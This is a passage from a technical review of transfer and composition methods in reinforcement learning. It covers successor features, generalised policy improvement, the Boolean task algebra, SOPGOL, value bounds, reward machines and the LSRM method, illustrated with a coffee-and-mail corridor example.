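Suppose the agent must now fetch both items, with a reward of 1 for the pickup that completes the pair. If it takes the coffee first, the reward must be 0 for the coffee and 1 for the mail, and the reverse if it takes the mail first. No fixed pair of weights can do both. Weights of 0.5 each would add up to 1, but they would also give half the reward to an agent that fetched the coffee and stopped. The transition rules have changed too. The first pickup no longer ends the episode, so the old successor features contain nothing about what comes after it, and the guarantee no longer applies.

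Adding memory to the state, as a reward machine does, allows the reward to be represented by a new feature that is 1 on the step that completes the pair and has a weight of 1. Even after the agent has re-evaluated its policies in this larger task, they are little help from cell 3. The coffee policy fetches the coffee and stays nearby, and the mail policy does the same with the mail. All four combinations in the table are therefore now worth 0, and the agent is guaranteed only to do no worse than 0.

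The same rule works in cell 4. The agent steps right to collect the coffee, then follows the mail policy to cell 0 and completes the pair, for a return of 0.59. Generalised policy improvement compares plans that take one freely chosen step and then follow one stored policy, so it finds a useful switch between policies only when the agent is already next to the place where it should switch.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

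Someone has to choose the features, and they may leave out something that matters later. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists this limitation. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) uses the rewards of earlier tasks as the features, so a policy's successor features are its ordinary Q-values on those tasks. If those rewards are sufficiently varied weighted sums of some unknown features, one can solve for the unknown features, so any new weighted sum of them is also a weighted sum of the earlier rewards.

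The 2018 paper also extends the guarantee to any reward function r, as long as the transition rules stay the same:

loss ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) × (‖r − r′‖ + minⱼ ‖r′ − rⱼ‖ + ε).

Here r′ is a reward function that the features can express, rⱼ is the reward function of stored task j, and ‖ ‖ is the largest difference on any single step. The new term, ‖r − r′‖, measures how badly the features describe the task. For the printer in cell 8, every weighted sum of the coffee and mail rewards is zero on arrival, so this term is at least 1 and the bound is at least 20. The theorem covers such a reward, but its bound gives no reason to expect success. The theorem also does not account for the episode ending at the printer, which changes the transition rules.

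Some rewards cannot be written as a weighted sum of the features. Suppose the features record the colour and shape of an object that the agent picks up, and the reward is 1 for an orange box or a blue triangle and 0 for a blue box or an orange triangle. The two rewarded objects have all four properties between them, so the four weights would have to add up to 2. The two unrewarded objects also have all four, so the same weights would have to add up to 0.

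*Successor Feature Representations* (Reinke and Alameda-Pineda, 2021) handles tasks whose rewards are not a weighted sum of features. For each policy, it learns the discounted probability of producing every combination of features, then multiplies that by the new task's reward for the combination. In a 2021 experiment with 300 tasks in sequence, ordinary successor features did about as well as this method when the rewards were close to a weighted sum, but collected less than half as much reward when they were furthest from one. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same representation and applies generalised policy improvement over a library of policies that can grow with each task.

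The more flexible method has two limitations. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda divided continuous features into bins, and the number of bin combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. The reward can also depend only on the features of the current step. For example, a task can reward collecting an orange box, but it can't reward collecting an orange box after a blue one unless a feature records what the agent has already collected.

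### Changed transition rules

These methods all assume that an action has the same effects in every task. If the corridor floor becomes slippery to the right, as in the earlier example, the agent should go left for the mail. But the stored successor features still give 0.9 for the coffee and 0.81 for the mail, so the agent goes right.

*A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) treats the old successor features as noisy measurements of the new ones and models them with Gaussian processes, a statistical method for estimating unknown functions. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) writes the transition probabilities, like the rewards, as a weighted sum, so a new floor is a new set of weights. The agent evaluates a stored policy by combining the new reward and transition weights with what it has learned about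 the policy. The result is exact only for the first step, because the stored knowledge about later steps still reflects the old floor.

Their bound therefore has two extra penalties for a mismatch in transitions. One is small if a single stored task has a similar floor. The other is small only if every stored task does, because any policy in the library may supply the highest value and so determine the action. For the slippery corridor and a single reward of 1, this second penalty alone is at least 1,800.

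Nikulski and colleagues trained the method on a 3-by-4 grid with four combinations of slipping probability and cost per step, then tested it on 620 combinations without further learning, supplying the true weights each time. It chose the best action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for an earlier successor-feature method with the same training. The test varied only parameters, and a different chance of slipping is a much smaller change than a pickup that no longer ends the episode.

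### Which policies to keep, and how many

Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that carries one set of successor features from task to task. On a 10-by-10 grid, this helped when the goal moved by one cell. When the goal moved between the four corners, it helped only if the agent went back to mostly random actions each time the goal moved. Episodes then took 34.5 steps on average, against 99.5 for a comparable Q-learning agent. When the agent took random actions a constant 30% of the time, it learned to reach the first corner but then hit the 200-step limit at the others, until the goal returned to the first corner.

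Lehnert and colleagues trace the failure to the definition of successor features, which describe where one particular policy leads. If the best action changes in one state, the successor features also change in the states that lead to that state. They conclude that old successor features can only be a starting point for finding the new best policy.

A library avoids overwriting the old features, but generalised policy improvement still needs at least one stored policy that reaches the rewarding event. Suppose an agent has learned only the mail policy and the new task is coffee. The mail policy never reaches the coffee machine, so every action from cell 3 is worth 0 and the agent has to choose at random.

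Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates*, train one policy for each reward feature, with a positive weight on that feature and negative weights on the rest. They show that these policies are enough for generalised policy improvement to earn the highest possible total reward on every task whose reward is a weighted sum of the features, assuming that actions have deterministic outcomes and that the agent can collect each feature without touching the others. The total is undiscounted, so a slow agent scores as well as a fast one. To guarantee the best discounted return in general, the agent would need a policy for every possible set of weights, and there are infinitely many.

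Every policy in the library also adds computation to each decision, because the agent evaluates all of them at every step. Barreto and colleagues suggest storing a new policy only if its task's weights are far enough from those already in the library. For tasks without such weights, Bossens and Sobey (2022), in *Lifetime Policy Reuse and the Importance of Task Capacity*, propose counting how many tasks one policy can solve accurately, which they call its *task capacity*. Their agent keeps a fixed number of policies, assigns each task to one of them, and keeps training them throughout.

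They tested this on 27 versions of balancing a pole on a cart, which differed in the masses and the length of the pole. From an estimated capacity of 3.4 tasks per policy, they calculated that the agent would need at least eight policies. Using a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network, they found the following scores out of 200 at the end of training:

| Number of policies | Final score |
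|---|---|
| 1 | 25 |
| 4 | 123 |
| 9 | 176 |
| 27 (one per task) | 180 |

Nine policies did nearly as well as 27 at the end of training, and better over training as a whole (162 against 148), because each policy got more practice. With too few policies, the agent forgot earlier tasks and suffered negative transfer. Nine were also enough for 125 tasks within the same range of masses and lengths.

In 18 tasks modelled on Pac-Man, the mazes differed, and the agent had to chase an object in some tasks and avoid it in others. The average reward kept rising with the number of policies, from 0.02 with one policy to 0.22 with nine and 0.31 with one per task. The number of policies an agent needs thus depends more on how varied the tasks are than on how many there are. Bossens and Sobey draw their tasks from a fixed pool, so they can choose the number of policies in advance. If a person keeps adding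 new events and longer chains, any number fixed in advance may become too small.

An agent with a large library of policies can also consult only some of them. The method of Nath and colleagues reuses only the policies from similar tasks, and it selects them without evaluating any policy on the new task. It estimates similarity from samples of states, actions and rewards, and repeats the selection as more data arrive. It scored 0.73 on the grid-navigation tasks, while a method that starts with half its weight spread evenly over the whole library and then learns the weights scored 0.55. On robot-arm tasks, however, learned weights did better than weights based on similarity.

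Task families in the navigation experiment also differed in how their observations looked, which helps a measure of this kind. In the corridor, "coffee", "mail" and "coffee or mail" look the same until the agent receives its first reward, so the measure would have little information for telling them apart when the agent most needs it.

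## Combining value functions with "and", "or" and "not"

When a task changes from "coffee and mail" to "coffee or mail", the agent has a new reward to discover, but it also has a formula that relates the new task to old ones. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) applies such a formula directly to stored values, so the agent can solve the new task before any learning on it. The result is exact under the paper's assumptions. However, the paper's "and" differs from the "and" in "fetch coffee and mail", and an agent that confuses the two may collect nothing.

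### Tasks as sets of good places

In the Boolean task algebra, all tasks share one environment with a fixed set of goals, which are states where an episode can end. A task divides these goals into good and bad. In the corridor the goals might be the mail in cell 0, the coffee machine in cell 5 and the office in cell 10, and the task "coffee" makes only cell 5 good. The connectives then work as set operations on the good goals. "Coffee or mail" makes cells 0 and 5 good, "not mail" makes cells 5 and 10 good, and "and" keeps only the goals that are good in both tasks.

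The same operations apply to rewards. At each goal, "or" takes the larger of the two tasks' rewards and "and" takes the smaller. "Not" adds the highest and lowest rewards that any task gives there and subtracts the task's own reward, which swaps high and low rewards.

All tasks must have the same states, actions and deterministic transition rules, and their rewards may differ only at the goals. Each goal gives one of two rewards, high or low. Future rewards are not discounted, so a small penalty per step encourages the agent to reach a goal quickly. In an experiment with four connected rooms, the penalty is 0.1 per step and the reward at a good goal is 2. The agent ends an episode by choosing to stay on a goal, so it can cross a goal without ending the episode.

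### One place or two errands

Here, "coffee and mail" means a single place that offers both, such as an office with its own coffee machine and mail tray. The algebra doesn't cover doing two errands one after the other, because a task's reward depends only on where the episode ends.

Someone who overlooks this might take the minimum of the agent's old Q-values for coffee and mail. With the usual discount of 0.9, the middle of the corridor then looks like this:

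| Cell and step | Coffee | Mail | Minimum | True value of both errands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3, left | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.478 |
| Cell 3, right | 0.900 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.531 |
| Cell 2, left | 0.656 | 0.900 | 0.656 | 0.531 |
| Cell 2, right | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.478 |

In both cells the minimum is higher for the worse step, so the agent steps left from cell 3 and right from cell 2, and moves back and forth forever. The minimum is the value of whichever item is further away, so it rises when the agent walks towards that item. Once the agent passes the midpoint, the other item is further away and the agent turns round. The estimate stays at 0.729, although the agent never earns anything.

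Control theorists treat the double errand, reaching two goals in either order, as a separate problem, which *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) calls "reach-reach". It also uses a minimum, but applies it to whole runs. Each run has one payoff per goal and the smaller one counts, so the result is positive only if the run reaches both. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) covers targets in a fixed order. The value of a sequence can be computed from the value of the same sequence without its first target, as long as the constraints do not become stricter after that target. The calculation works backwards from the last target and solves a new problem at each stage, whereas the algebra only combines stored numbers.

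### One value for every goal

Ordinary Q-values fail even when one place satisfies both conditions. Suppose the office in cell 10 gets its own coffee machine and mail tray. An ordinary Q-value reflects only the most attractive goal, which from cell 3 is still cell 5 for coffee and cell 0 for mail. Neither Q-value reflects the office, so an agent that follows the minimum of the two keeps moving between cells 2 and 3.

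Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore add the goal to the Q-value. The *extended* value Q̄(s, g, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then heading for goal g, whether g is good or bad. During training, an agent heading for g that ends the episode at another goal receives a penalty too large for any saving in steps to offset. The penalty must be at least the gap between the highest and lowest rewards, multiplied by the number of steps between the two states furthest apart. With the rewards of the four-room experiment, that is 2.1 × 10 = 21 in the corridor. The agent can use each step to update the values for all the goals it has met so far.

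The rules for the connectives then apply to each goal separately:

Q̄(A or B) = max(Q̄(A), Q̄(B))

Q̄(A and B) = min(Q̄(A), Q̄(B))

Q̄(not A) = Q̄(all) + Q̄(none) − Q̄(A)

"All" is the task in which every goal is good, and "none" is the task in which every goal is bad. The rules work because the best route to a goal is the same in every task, and only the reward on arrival differs. The agent takes the action with the highest value across all goals, which amounts to generalised policy improvement with one policy per goal.

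The next table gives the values from cell 3 in the original corridor, where the office has no machine or tray. It uses the rewards of the four-room experiment and a reward of −0.1 for stopping at a bad goal.

| Task | Heading for mail | Heading for coffee | Heading for office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 1.7 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Coffee | −0.4 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| Coffee or mail | 1.7 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| Not mail | −0.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
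| Coffee and mail | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

For "coffee and mail", every goal has the value it would have in the task "none", which means that no single place satisfies the formula. An agent that ignored this and chose the goal with the highest value would walk to the coffee machine and stop, because that ends the episode with the highest return. If cell 10 had both a coffee machine and a mail tray, the last entry would be 1.3, and the agent would walk past the first coffee machine to cell 10.

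The algebra can handle errands if the state includes the items the agent holds and the agent can stop anywhere. "Holding coffee" and "holding mail" are then tasks, and the end states that are good for both are those where the agent holds both items. But the agent must learn to reach those states when it learns its extended values, so it has already practised fetching both. Each further item also doubles the number of combinations it must learn to reach.

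### What a few learned tasks cover

Each base task labels every goal good or bad, so K base tasks can tell 2^K goals apart. Since any subset of those goals can be the good ones in a task, K base tasks cover 2^(2^K) tasks, which is 16 for two base tasks and 256 for three. In the four rooms, the agent learned "either of the top rooms" and "either of the left rooms". It could then solve all 16 tasks, including the one whose only good goal was in the bottom right room, which neither base task had rewarded. For a version with 40 goals, Nangue Tasse and colleagues needed seven base tasks, while an earlier method that handles only "or" needed 40. Extended values took more practice to learn than ordinary ones, but only by a constant factor.

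They also tested the method in a video game where the agent sees only images and collects objects of two shapes and three colours. After learning to collect blue objects and to collect squares, the agent could collect blue squares, anything blue or square, or objects with exactly one of the two properties, without further training.

These counts overstate how versatile the agent is, because every task consists of ending in one of a set of places, and the agent has already learned the way to each place. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that two extended value functions are enough for any number of goals when the environment has no chance events. The agent learns the value functions for "all" and "none", works out which goals are good under the formula, and looks up each good goal in "all" and each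 bad one in "none". In rooms with up to 16 goals, this method reached the best policy sooner than combining base tasks did. In the video game the two methods performed equally well in the end, but the base tasks took more training in total.

When actions have random outcomes, value functions cannot in general be combined exactly. Suppose the agent in cell 3 can also jump, landing on the coffee or the mail with equal probability. For "coffee or mail" the jump always succeeds, so with a discount of 0.9 its value is 1, compared with 0.9 for stepping right. But its value is only 0.5 for coffee alone and 0.5 for mail alone. Taking the maximum of these gives the jump a value of 0.5, so the agent walks instead. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof construct environments in which every non-empty set of good goals has a different best action, so the number of policies the agent would have to consider grows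 exponentially with the number of goals.

In practice the loss can be small. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that combined policies were optimal or very close to it in tests with random effects. When Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof raised the chance of slipping from 0 to 0.5 in the 16-goal rooms, combined policies stayed near the best possible return at first, then fell increasingly short. Combining base tasks did worse than using the two functions. They suspect errors build up through repeated operations, especially "not", which adds and subtracts three imperfect estimates.

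### Deciding whether a task needs a new skill

An agent often has to work from rewards alone, without a formula for the task. *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2022) presents a method for finding the formula, called SOPGOL ("sum of products with goal-oriented learning"). Nangue Tasse's doctoral thesis, *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition* (2024), describes the method in full.

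The agent describes each task by a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every good goal, and fills in the row for a new task from the rewards it gets when episodes end. It then builds a formula by a textbook method from Boolean logic. For each goal that is good in the new task, it joins all the stored tasks with "and", putting "not" before those in which that goal is bad, and it joins the resulting expressions with "or". If evaluating the formula on the stored rows gives the new row, the agent uses the combined values and learns no new skill. Otherwise it trains a new extended value function and adds it to the library. During this training it chooses actions by the larger of the combined estimate and the new one, so it still draws on the old skills.

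Suppose the corridor has a fourth goal, the printer in cell 8, and the agent has learned "mail" and "coffee". For the new task "office or printer", the procedure gives "not mail and not coffee", which matches, so the agent can go straight to the printer. For "office" alone, the procedure gives the same formula, but this also makes the printer good, so the rows differ. The agent then learns a new skill, because neither stored task separates the office from the printer.

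An incorrect row can lead the agent to a poor decision. In the task "coffee or mail", if the agent counts unvisited goals as bad and reaches the coffee first, its row matches the stored task "coffee". It then follows the coffee values, so from cell 1 it walks four steps to the coffee instead of one to the mail, until it finds by a random detour that mail is good too.

Nangue Tasse bounds the error of the combined values. If actions have no random effects, the stored values are accurate to within ε, and the formula matches the new task, then the combined values are also accurate to within ε. If the formula does not match, the bound rises by the full difference between the high and low rewards, which is the largest difference there can be between any two tasks. The bound is therefore just as loose for a formula that is nearly right as for one that is completely wrong.

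With random effects, the bound on the return that the policy loses is

loss ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) × ((m + n) × Δ + ε),

where Δ is the difference between the high and low rewards. The term m is 0 if the formula matches and 1 if it doesn't, and n is 0 if the new task has a single good goal and 1 otherwise. For a task with two good goals, a discount of 0.9 and rewards of 0 and 1, the bound is at least 20, although no return can exceed 1. The comparable bound for generalised policy improvement is weaker still, because it requires the new task to resemble one stored task, while SOPGOL can use any formula over them.

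The number of skills the agent has to learn is also limited. To express every task on G goals, it needs at least log₂ G skills, rounded up, and it never stores more than G, because each new skill must separate goals that the stored skills do not distinguish. With 40 goals there are about a trillion tasks, and between 6 and 40 skills cover them all. The upper limit holds even if the mix of tasks changes over time, so it also applies when a person writes the tasks in any order. MaxQInit's guarantee requires a fixed pool of tasks and a minimum probability for each. SOPGOL's limit depends on a fixed set of goals, so it does not cover a new printer or a longer chain of errands.

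Nangue Tasse tested SOPGOL in a room where the agent picks up objects of three types and five colours, which gives 15 goals and 32,768 tasks. After training on four base tasks, the agent recognised that three test tasks needed no new skill, and it did better from the start than a deep Q-network learning from scratch. Another agent, which had learned only three colours and "key", was given the task "yellow box" and inferred that the target was yellow and not a key. Picking up yellow objects was sometimes right, so it still started ahead of the deep Q-network, and it then learned the missing skill. These results are averages of only four runs.

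A larger experiment used 40 goals in the four rooms, and moves slipped 10% of the time. The agent faced 50 tasks in sequence, over 25 runs. In the worst order, each of the first 40 tasks had a single good goal, different from the others, so the agent had to learn all 40 tasks. When each task's goals were drawn at random, the agent learned almost as quickly as when the base tasks came first.

### Limits on the value of a combined task

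When a combined value is not exact, one can still work out limits on the true value. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the new reward at every step is a known function of the old rewards at that step. The states, actions, transition rules and discount stay the same, but actions may have random effects and rewards may occur anywhere. These limits on the new task's Q-values require no further training:

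| New reward at each step | Limit on the new Q-value |
|---|---|
| Larger of the old rewards ("or") | At least the maximum of the old Q-values |
| Smaller of the old rewards ("and") | At most the minimum of the old Q-values |
| Old reward with its sign reversed ("not") | At least minus the old Q-value |
| Sum of old rewards with positive weights | At most the same weighted sum of old Q-values |

The jump fits the first row, since its true value of 1 is above the maximum of 0.5. If an agent's estimate for an "or" task falls below an old Q-value, the agent can raise the estimate to that Q-value without further evidence. The limits also show how far to trust the maximum or minimum. In the corridor, no step earns both the coffee and the mail reward, so an "and" of the two rewards is worth 0. The minimum of 0.729 is therefore a correct but useless upper limit.

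Adamczyk and colleagues also derive a lower limit by subtracting the best return in an auxiliary task from the minimum. The reward in this task is the amount by which the minimum violates the Bellman equation at each step. Moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3 earns 0.073 per step in the auxiliary task, or 0.729 in total, so the lower limit for stepping left from cell 3 is 0. The gap between 0 and 0.729 shows that the agent should not rely on the combined value, but the agent must solve the auxiliary task to find this gap.

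They tested the simpler limits on a 6-by-6 grid, where the new task rewarded cells on the left or the bottom and the agent had already learned each side separately. Adding violations of the "or" limit to the network's training error removed those violations fastest. Applying the limit only when the agent chose an action also gave high rewards, but left the network's values wrong. Either old policy already solves this "or" task, so high rewards did not show that the values were accurate. The later *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (2024) derives upper and lower limits from any earlier estimate, for any type of combination, using only the data the agent collects anyway.

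Vora and Zhang (2025), in *Reward Adaptation Via Q-Manipulation*, use upper and lower limits on the value of each action to rule out some actions before learning starts. For each old reward, the agent stores the values of the best and worst policies. If the new reward is a sum of old ones with non-negative weights, the weighted sum of the best values is an upper limit. For a lower limit, the agent adds the best value for one reward to the worst values for the others, with the same weights. It does this for each reward in turn and keeps the highest total. It then tightens both limits by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly, assuming the most favourable outcome of each action for the upper limit and the least favourable for the lower one. If an action's upper limit is below another action's lower limit, the agent can discard it without losing the best policy.

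One test shows where this approach beats comparing stored policies. In a grid, some cells pay 1 dollar, others pay 1 euro, and mixed cells pay 0.6 of each. An agent that values both currencies earns 1.2 from a mixed cell, but policies trained on one currency may never go there. Q-Manipulation learned this task much faster than an agent that started from successor features. When actions had no random effects, the upper and lower limits both equalled the true values, so the agent needed no learning at all. However, the method requires the reward function and a list of the states each action can lead to. Without random effects, these form a complete model of the task, so the agent could solve it by planning alone, without transfer.

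The advantage shrank as the number of possible outcomes per action grew. For rewards that are not weighted sums, such as the cube of a sum, Vora and Zhang have only approximate starting limits, and these limits can rule out the best action. In their tests the method still learned faster than the alternatives, but by a smaller margin.

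## Splitting a task into logical steps and reusing the solved ones

With the Boolean task algebra, an agent can handle "coffee, then office" only if it has already practised reaching every combination of items. Another approach breaks a task into steps and keeps a separate set of values for each. A person writes the task as a logical formula, and after every event the agent works out what remains to do. If the same work remains in two tasks, the agent can use the same values for both.

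### Event labels and temporal logic

An *event label* is the set of events that are true at one step, and a labelling function gives the label for each state. In the corridor, the label is {coffee} in cell 5, {mail} in cell 0, {office} in cell 10, and empty everywhere else. Zheng and colleagues use eight events in OfficeWorld: getting coffee, getting mail, being at the office, touching furniture, and being at each of the four marked places, A to D.

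Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences of labels. Its formulas combine events with the ordinary connectives "and", "or" and "not" and with operators for time:

| Operator | When it is true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Next φ | φ is true at the next step | Next, office |
| φ until ψ | ψ becomes true at some step, and φ is true at every step before it | No furniture until coffee |
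| Eventually φ | φ is true now or at some later step | Eventually coffee |

The formula for "fetch both" is "eventually coffee and eventually mail". The formula for "coffee, then office" is "eventually (coffee and next eventually office)", because the agent must visit the office after getting the coffee.

*Progression* takes a formula and a label and returns the formula that the rest of the run must satisfy. An event becomes "true" if the label contains it and "false" otherwise. "Next φ" becomes φ. "Eventually φ" becomes "(φ after progression) or (eventually φ)", since the agent can satisfy φ now or later. Progression applies separately to each part of a formula built with connectives.

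Suppose the formula is "coffee, then office" and the agent picks up the coffee. Inside the brackets, "coffee" becomes "true" and "next eventually office" becomes "eventually office". The full result is "eventually office, or coffee and then office". The second option includes a visit to the office, so the formula shortens to "eventually office". For "fetch both", the same event leaves "eventually mail". For "coffee or mail", it leaves "true", which means the task is complete.

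### How one step updates every machine state

These remainders are the states of a reward machine. The machine has a finite set of states, a starting state, one or more final states, a function that gives the next state for each state and label, and a function that gives the reward. *RM-VLM* (2026) uses a common version with two final states, one for success and one for failure. Progressing a formula by every possible label, then doing the same to each result, produces the whole machine. The three unfinished states for "fetch both" are "coffee and mail", "coffee" and "mail". The last two are themselves tasks that the agent may have solved before.

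The algorithm QRM (Q-learning for reward machines) keeps a separate table of Q-values for each machine state. After each step from cell s to cell s′, it updates all the tables, including those for states the machine is not in:

Q_u(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q_u(s, a) + α × [R(u, label) + 0.9 × max Q_u′(s′, a′)], for every machine state u.

R(u, label) is the reward the machine would give if it were in state u, and u′ is the state it would move to. Suppose an agent with the task "coffee, then office" steps from cell 9 into the office without coffee. It receives no reward, and in its table for "coffee, then office" the coffee is still five steps away. In the table for "office", the same step counts as a success, so the entry for stepping right from cell 9 moves towards 1. The agent therefore learns how to deliver coffee before it has picked any up.

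Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, note that these updates are the same as ordinary Q-learning updates on the combined states of environment and machine. When its values are stored in a table, QRM therefore converges to the best policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning. The agent has to know the machine, because it uses the machine to calculate rewards it did not receive. The effects of its actions must also not depend on the machine's state. If carrying coffee slowed the robot down, steps taken empty-handed would give the wrong values for steps taken with coffee.

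### A "then" operator

Zheng and colleagues use these tools for lifelong learning in a method called LSRM. The LTL formula "eventually (coffee and next eventually office)" does not contain "eventually coffee" as a separate part, so an agent can't split it into two subtasks. They add an operator, "then", to make this split possible. A run satisfies "φ then ψ" if some opening stretch satisfies φ and everything after the first such stretch satisfies ψ. "Coffee then office" and "office then coffee" therefore split into the same two subtasks.

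They state several laws for rewriting formulas that use "then". The operator is associative, so moving the brackets in a chain doesn't change its meaning. It also distributes over "and" and "or" on either side. For example, "(coffee then office) and (mail then office)" equals "(coffee and mail) then office".

Zheng and colleagues state the laws for all formulas, but the ones that pull out a shared last step do not hold in general. Suppose the last step is "reach the office without touching furniture". An agent fetches coffee, bumps into a chair, fetches mail and walks cleanly to the office. It has completed "(coffee and mail) then" this step but not "coffee then" this step, because it touched furniture between the coffee and the office. The two forms are equivalent when the last step only requires something to happen eventually, and also in the paper's OfficeWorld tasks, where the agent has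 to avoid furniture from the start.

A task can have several forms, and LSRM chooses the one with the fewest parts that the agent has not yet solved. Suppose the agent has learned to deliver coffee and to deliver mail, and must now deliver both. LSRM uses "(coffee then office) and (mail then office)", which has no unsolved parts, rather than "(coffee and mail) then office", in which "coffee and mail" is unsolved.

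### A memory that grows with each task

LSRM keeps one reward machine for the agent's whole life, with a table of Q-values for each state and a list of the formulas learned so far. To add a task, it stores the task's formula as a new state. Next, it splits off the first part of any "then" in the formula and progresses the formula by every label. Any formula it has not seen becomes another state, and the procedure repeats until no new formulas appear.

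Zheng and colleagues trace this for "coffee then office" followed by "mail then office":

| Stage | Formulas added | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Task complete | The final state |
| First task | Coffee then office | The task itself |
| | Coffee | Split off at "then" |
| | Office | What is left after the coffee event |
| Second task | Mail then office | The task itself |
| | Mail | Split off at "then" |

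The second task adds two states instead of three, because the only step left after picking up the mail is "office", which the machine already has. In the corridor, the new task takes 13 steps from cell 3, and the last ten use the existing table for "office". The agent may know little about "office" in cells 0 to 2, which it had little reason to visit before. But QRM updates every table at each step, so searching for the mail improves the "office" values too.

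For the first three steps, the agent has nothing to reuse. "Mail" is new and can't be split further, so LSRM gives it random starting values, and the agent has to find the mail by exploring.

### Four ways to set the starting values

When a new formula does have solved parts, LSRM combines their Q-values to fill the new table, and QRM then continues learning from there. Zheng and colleagues compare four rules:

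- **Average:** take the mean of the two parts' Q-values for each action.
- **Maximum:** compare the two parts' best Q-values in the current state, and copy all the values of the part whose best is higher.
- **Left:** copy the values of the first part.
- **Right:** copy the values of the second part.

The next table applies these rules to an empty-handed agent in cell 3 of the corridor, assuming that the values of the parts are exact.

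| Task | Rule | Start: left | Start: right | True: left | True: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and mail | Average | 0.770 | 0.778 | 0.478 | 0.531 |
| Coffee or mail | Maximum | 0.729 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.900 |
| Mail then office | Left | 0.810 | 0.656 | 0.282 | 0.229 |
| Mail then office | Right | 0.430 | 0.531 | 0.282 | 0.229 |
| (Coffee then office) and (mail then office) | Average | 0.356 | 0.380 | 0.282 | 0.229 |

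For "coffee and mail", averaging correctly sends the agent to the coffee first, but it overestimates the value of that choice, at 0.78 instead of 0.53. Averaging avoids the endless back-and-forth that taking the minimum causes, because discounted values rise more steeply close to a goal, so a step towards the nearer item raises its value by more than it lowers the value of the further one.

The estimate is too high because it leaves out the second errand. Once the agent picks up the coffee, only "mail" is left, and the table for "mail" is already correct. With a learning rate of 1, the estimate for stepping right from cell 4 drops to its true value, 0.59, after that one pickup. Estimates elsewhere are still too high, so in its second episode the agent turns back at cell 4 and wanders until those estimates drop too.

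For "coffee or mail", the rule copies the whole row for coffee, so its value for going left is too low (0.729 instead of 0.81). This doesn't matter when actions have no random effects, because the value of the best action is still correct.

For "mail then office", the "right" rule copies the values for "office", so the agent starts towards the office and away from the mail. The "left" rule copies the values for "mail", so the agent starts towards the mail. Both rules overestimate the values for the whole task. If a task joins plain "eventually" steps using only "and" and "then", completing the whole task also completes each part, so the average, left and right rules never set an initial value too low if the parts' values are exact. In such tasks, a bad choice of rule delays the agent but does not leave it stuck.

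The last row shows that having the fewest unsolved parts does not always give the agent a good start. Delivering both items takes 13 steps if the agent fetches the mail first, because it then passes the coffee machine on its way to the office, and 17 if it fetches the coffee first. Averaging the two solved deliveries still sends the agent to the coffee first. The other form of the task does too, since "coffee and mail" on its own begins with the coffee.

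### Results in OfficeWorld and Minecraft

Zheng and colleagues tested LSRM in OfficeWorld and in a simple grid version of Minecraft, where an agent gathers materials and makes objects. They measured the average number of steps the agent needed to complete its tasks during training and averaged the results over 20 trials. They compared LSRM with two methods that learn each task from scratch, QRM and QRM with reward shaping, which gives extra rewards as the machine moves closer to its final state.

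They first tested the rules for combining values, using seven solved tasks in OfficeWorld and six in Minecraft. From these they built seven new tasks in each setting, such as "go to B then C, and get mail then go to D". In both settings, averaging worked best for "and", the maximum for "or", and the left rule for "then". All the rules beat both baselines by a wide margin, except that the right rule did not beat learning from scratch on "then" tasks in OfficeWorld. This fits the corridor example, where the right rule sends the agent towards the second subtask first.

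In another test, agents learned a task faster using the form with the fewest unsolved parts than using the alternatives. The tasks were delivering coffee and mail in OfficeWorld and making a bed in Minecraft.

The last experiment gave the agent tasks in sequence, two in each phase. OfficeWorld had six tasks and 30,000 training steps per phase:

| Phase | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coffee to A | Mail to B |
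| 2 | Coffee to the office | Mail to the office |
| 3 | Coffee and mail to the office | B, then A |

The Minecraft experiment had ten tasks and 400,000 steps per phase. LSRM with the best rule for each operator had no advantage in the first phase, when it had nothing to reuse, but learned faster than both baselines from the second phase on. With the worst rules, it did slightly worse but still beat plain QRM.

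### How far the generalisation goes

Zheng and colleagues conclude that LSRM achieves "systematic out-of-distribution generalisation" in tasks written in formal languages. The test tasks did differ in structure from earlier ones, since some joined old tasks with a new connective or put them in sequence. In the last Minecraft phase, "get gold" was "make a bridge" followed by one more event, and "get gem" was "make an axe" followed by one more, so both chains were longer than the agent had seen.

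The experiments, however, measured how much faster the agent learned such tasks. It still trained on every new task, so the results don't show how well it would do without further learning. They also don't show whether LSRM beats other ways of reusing knowledge, such as the stored policies of earlier methods, because the baselines started from scratch.

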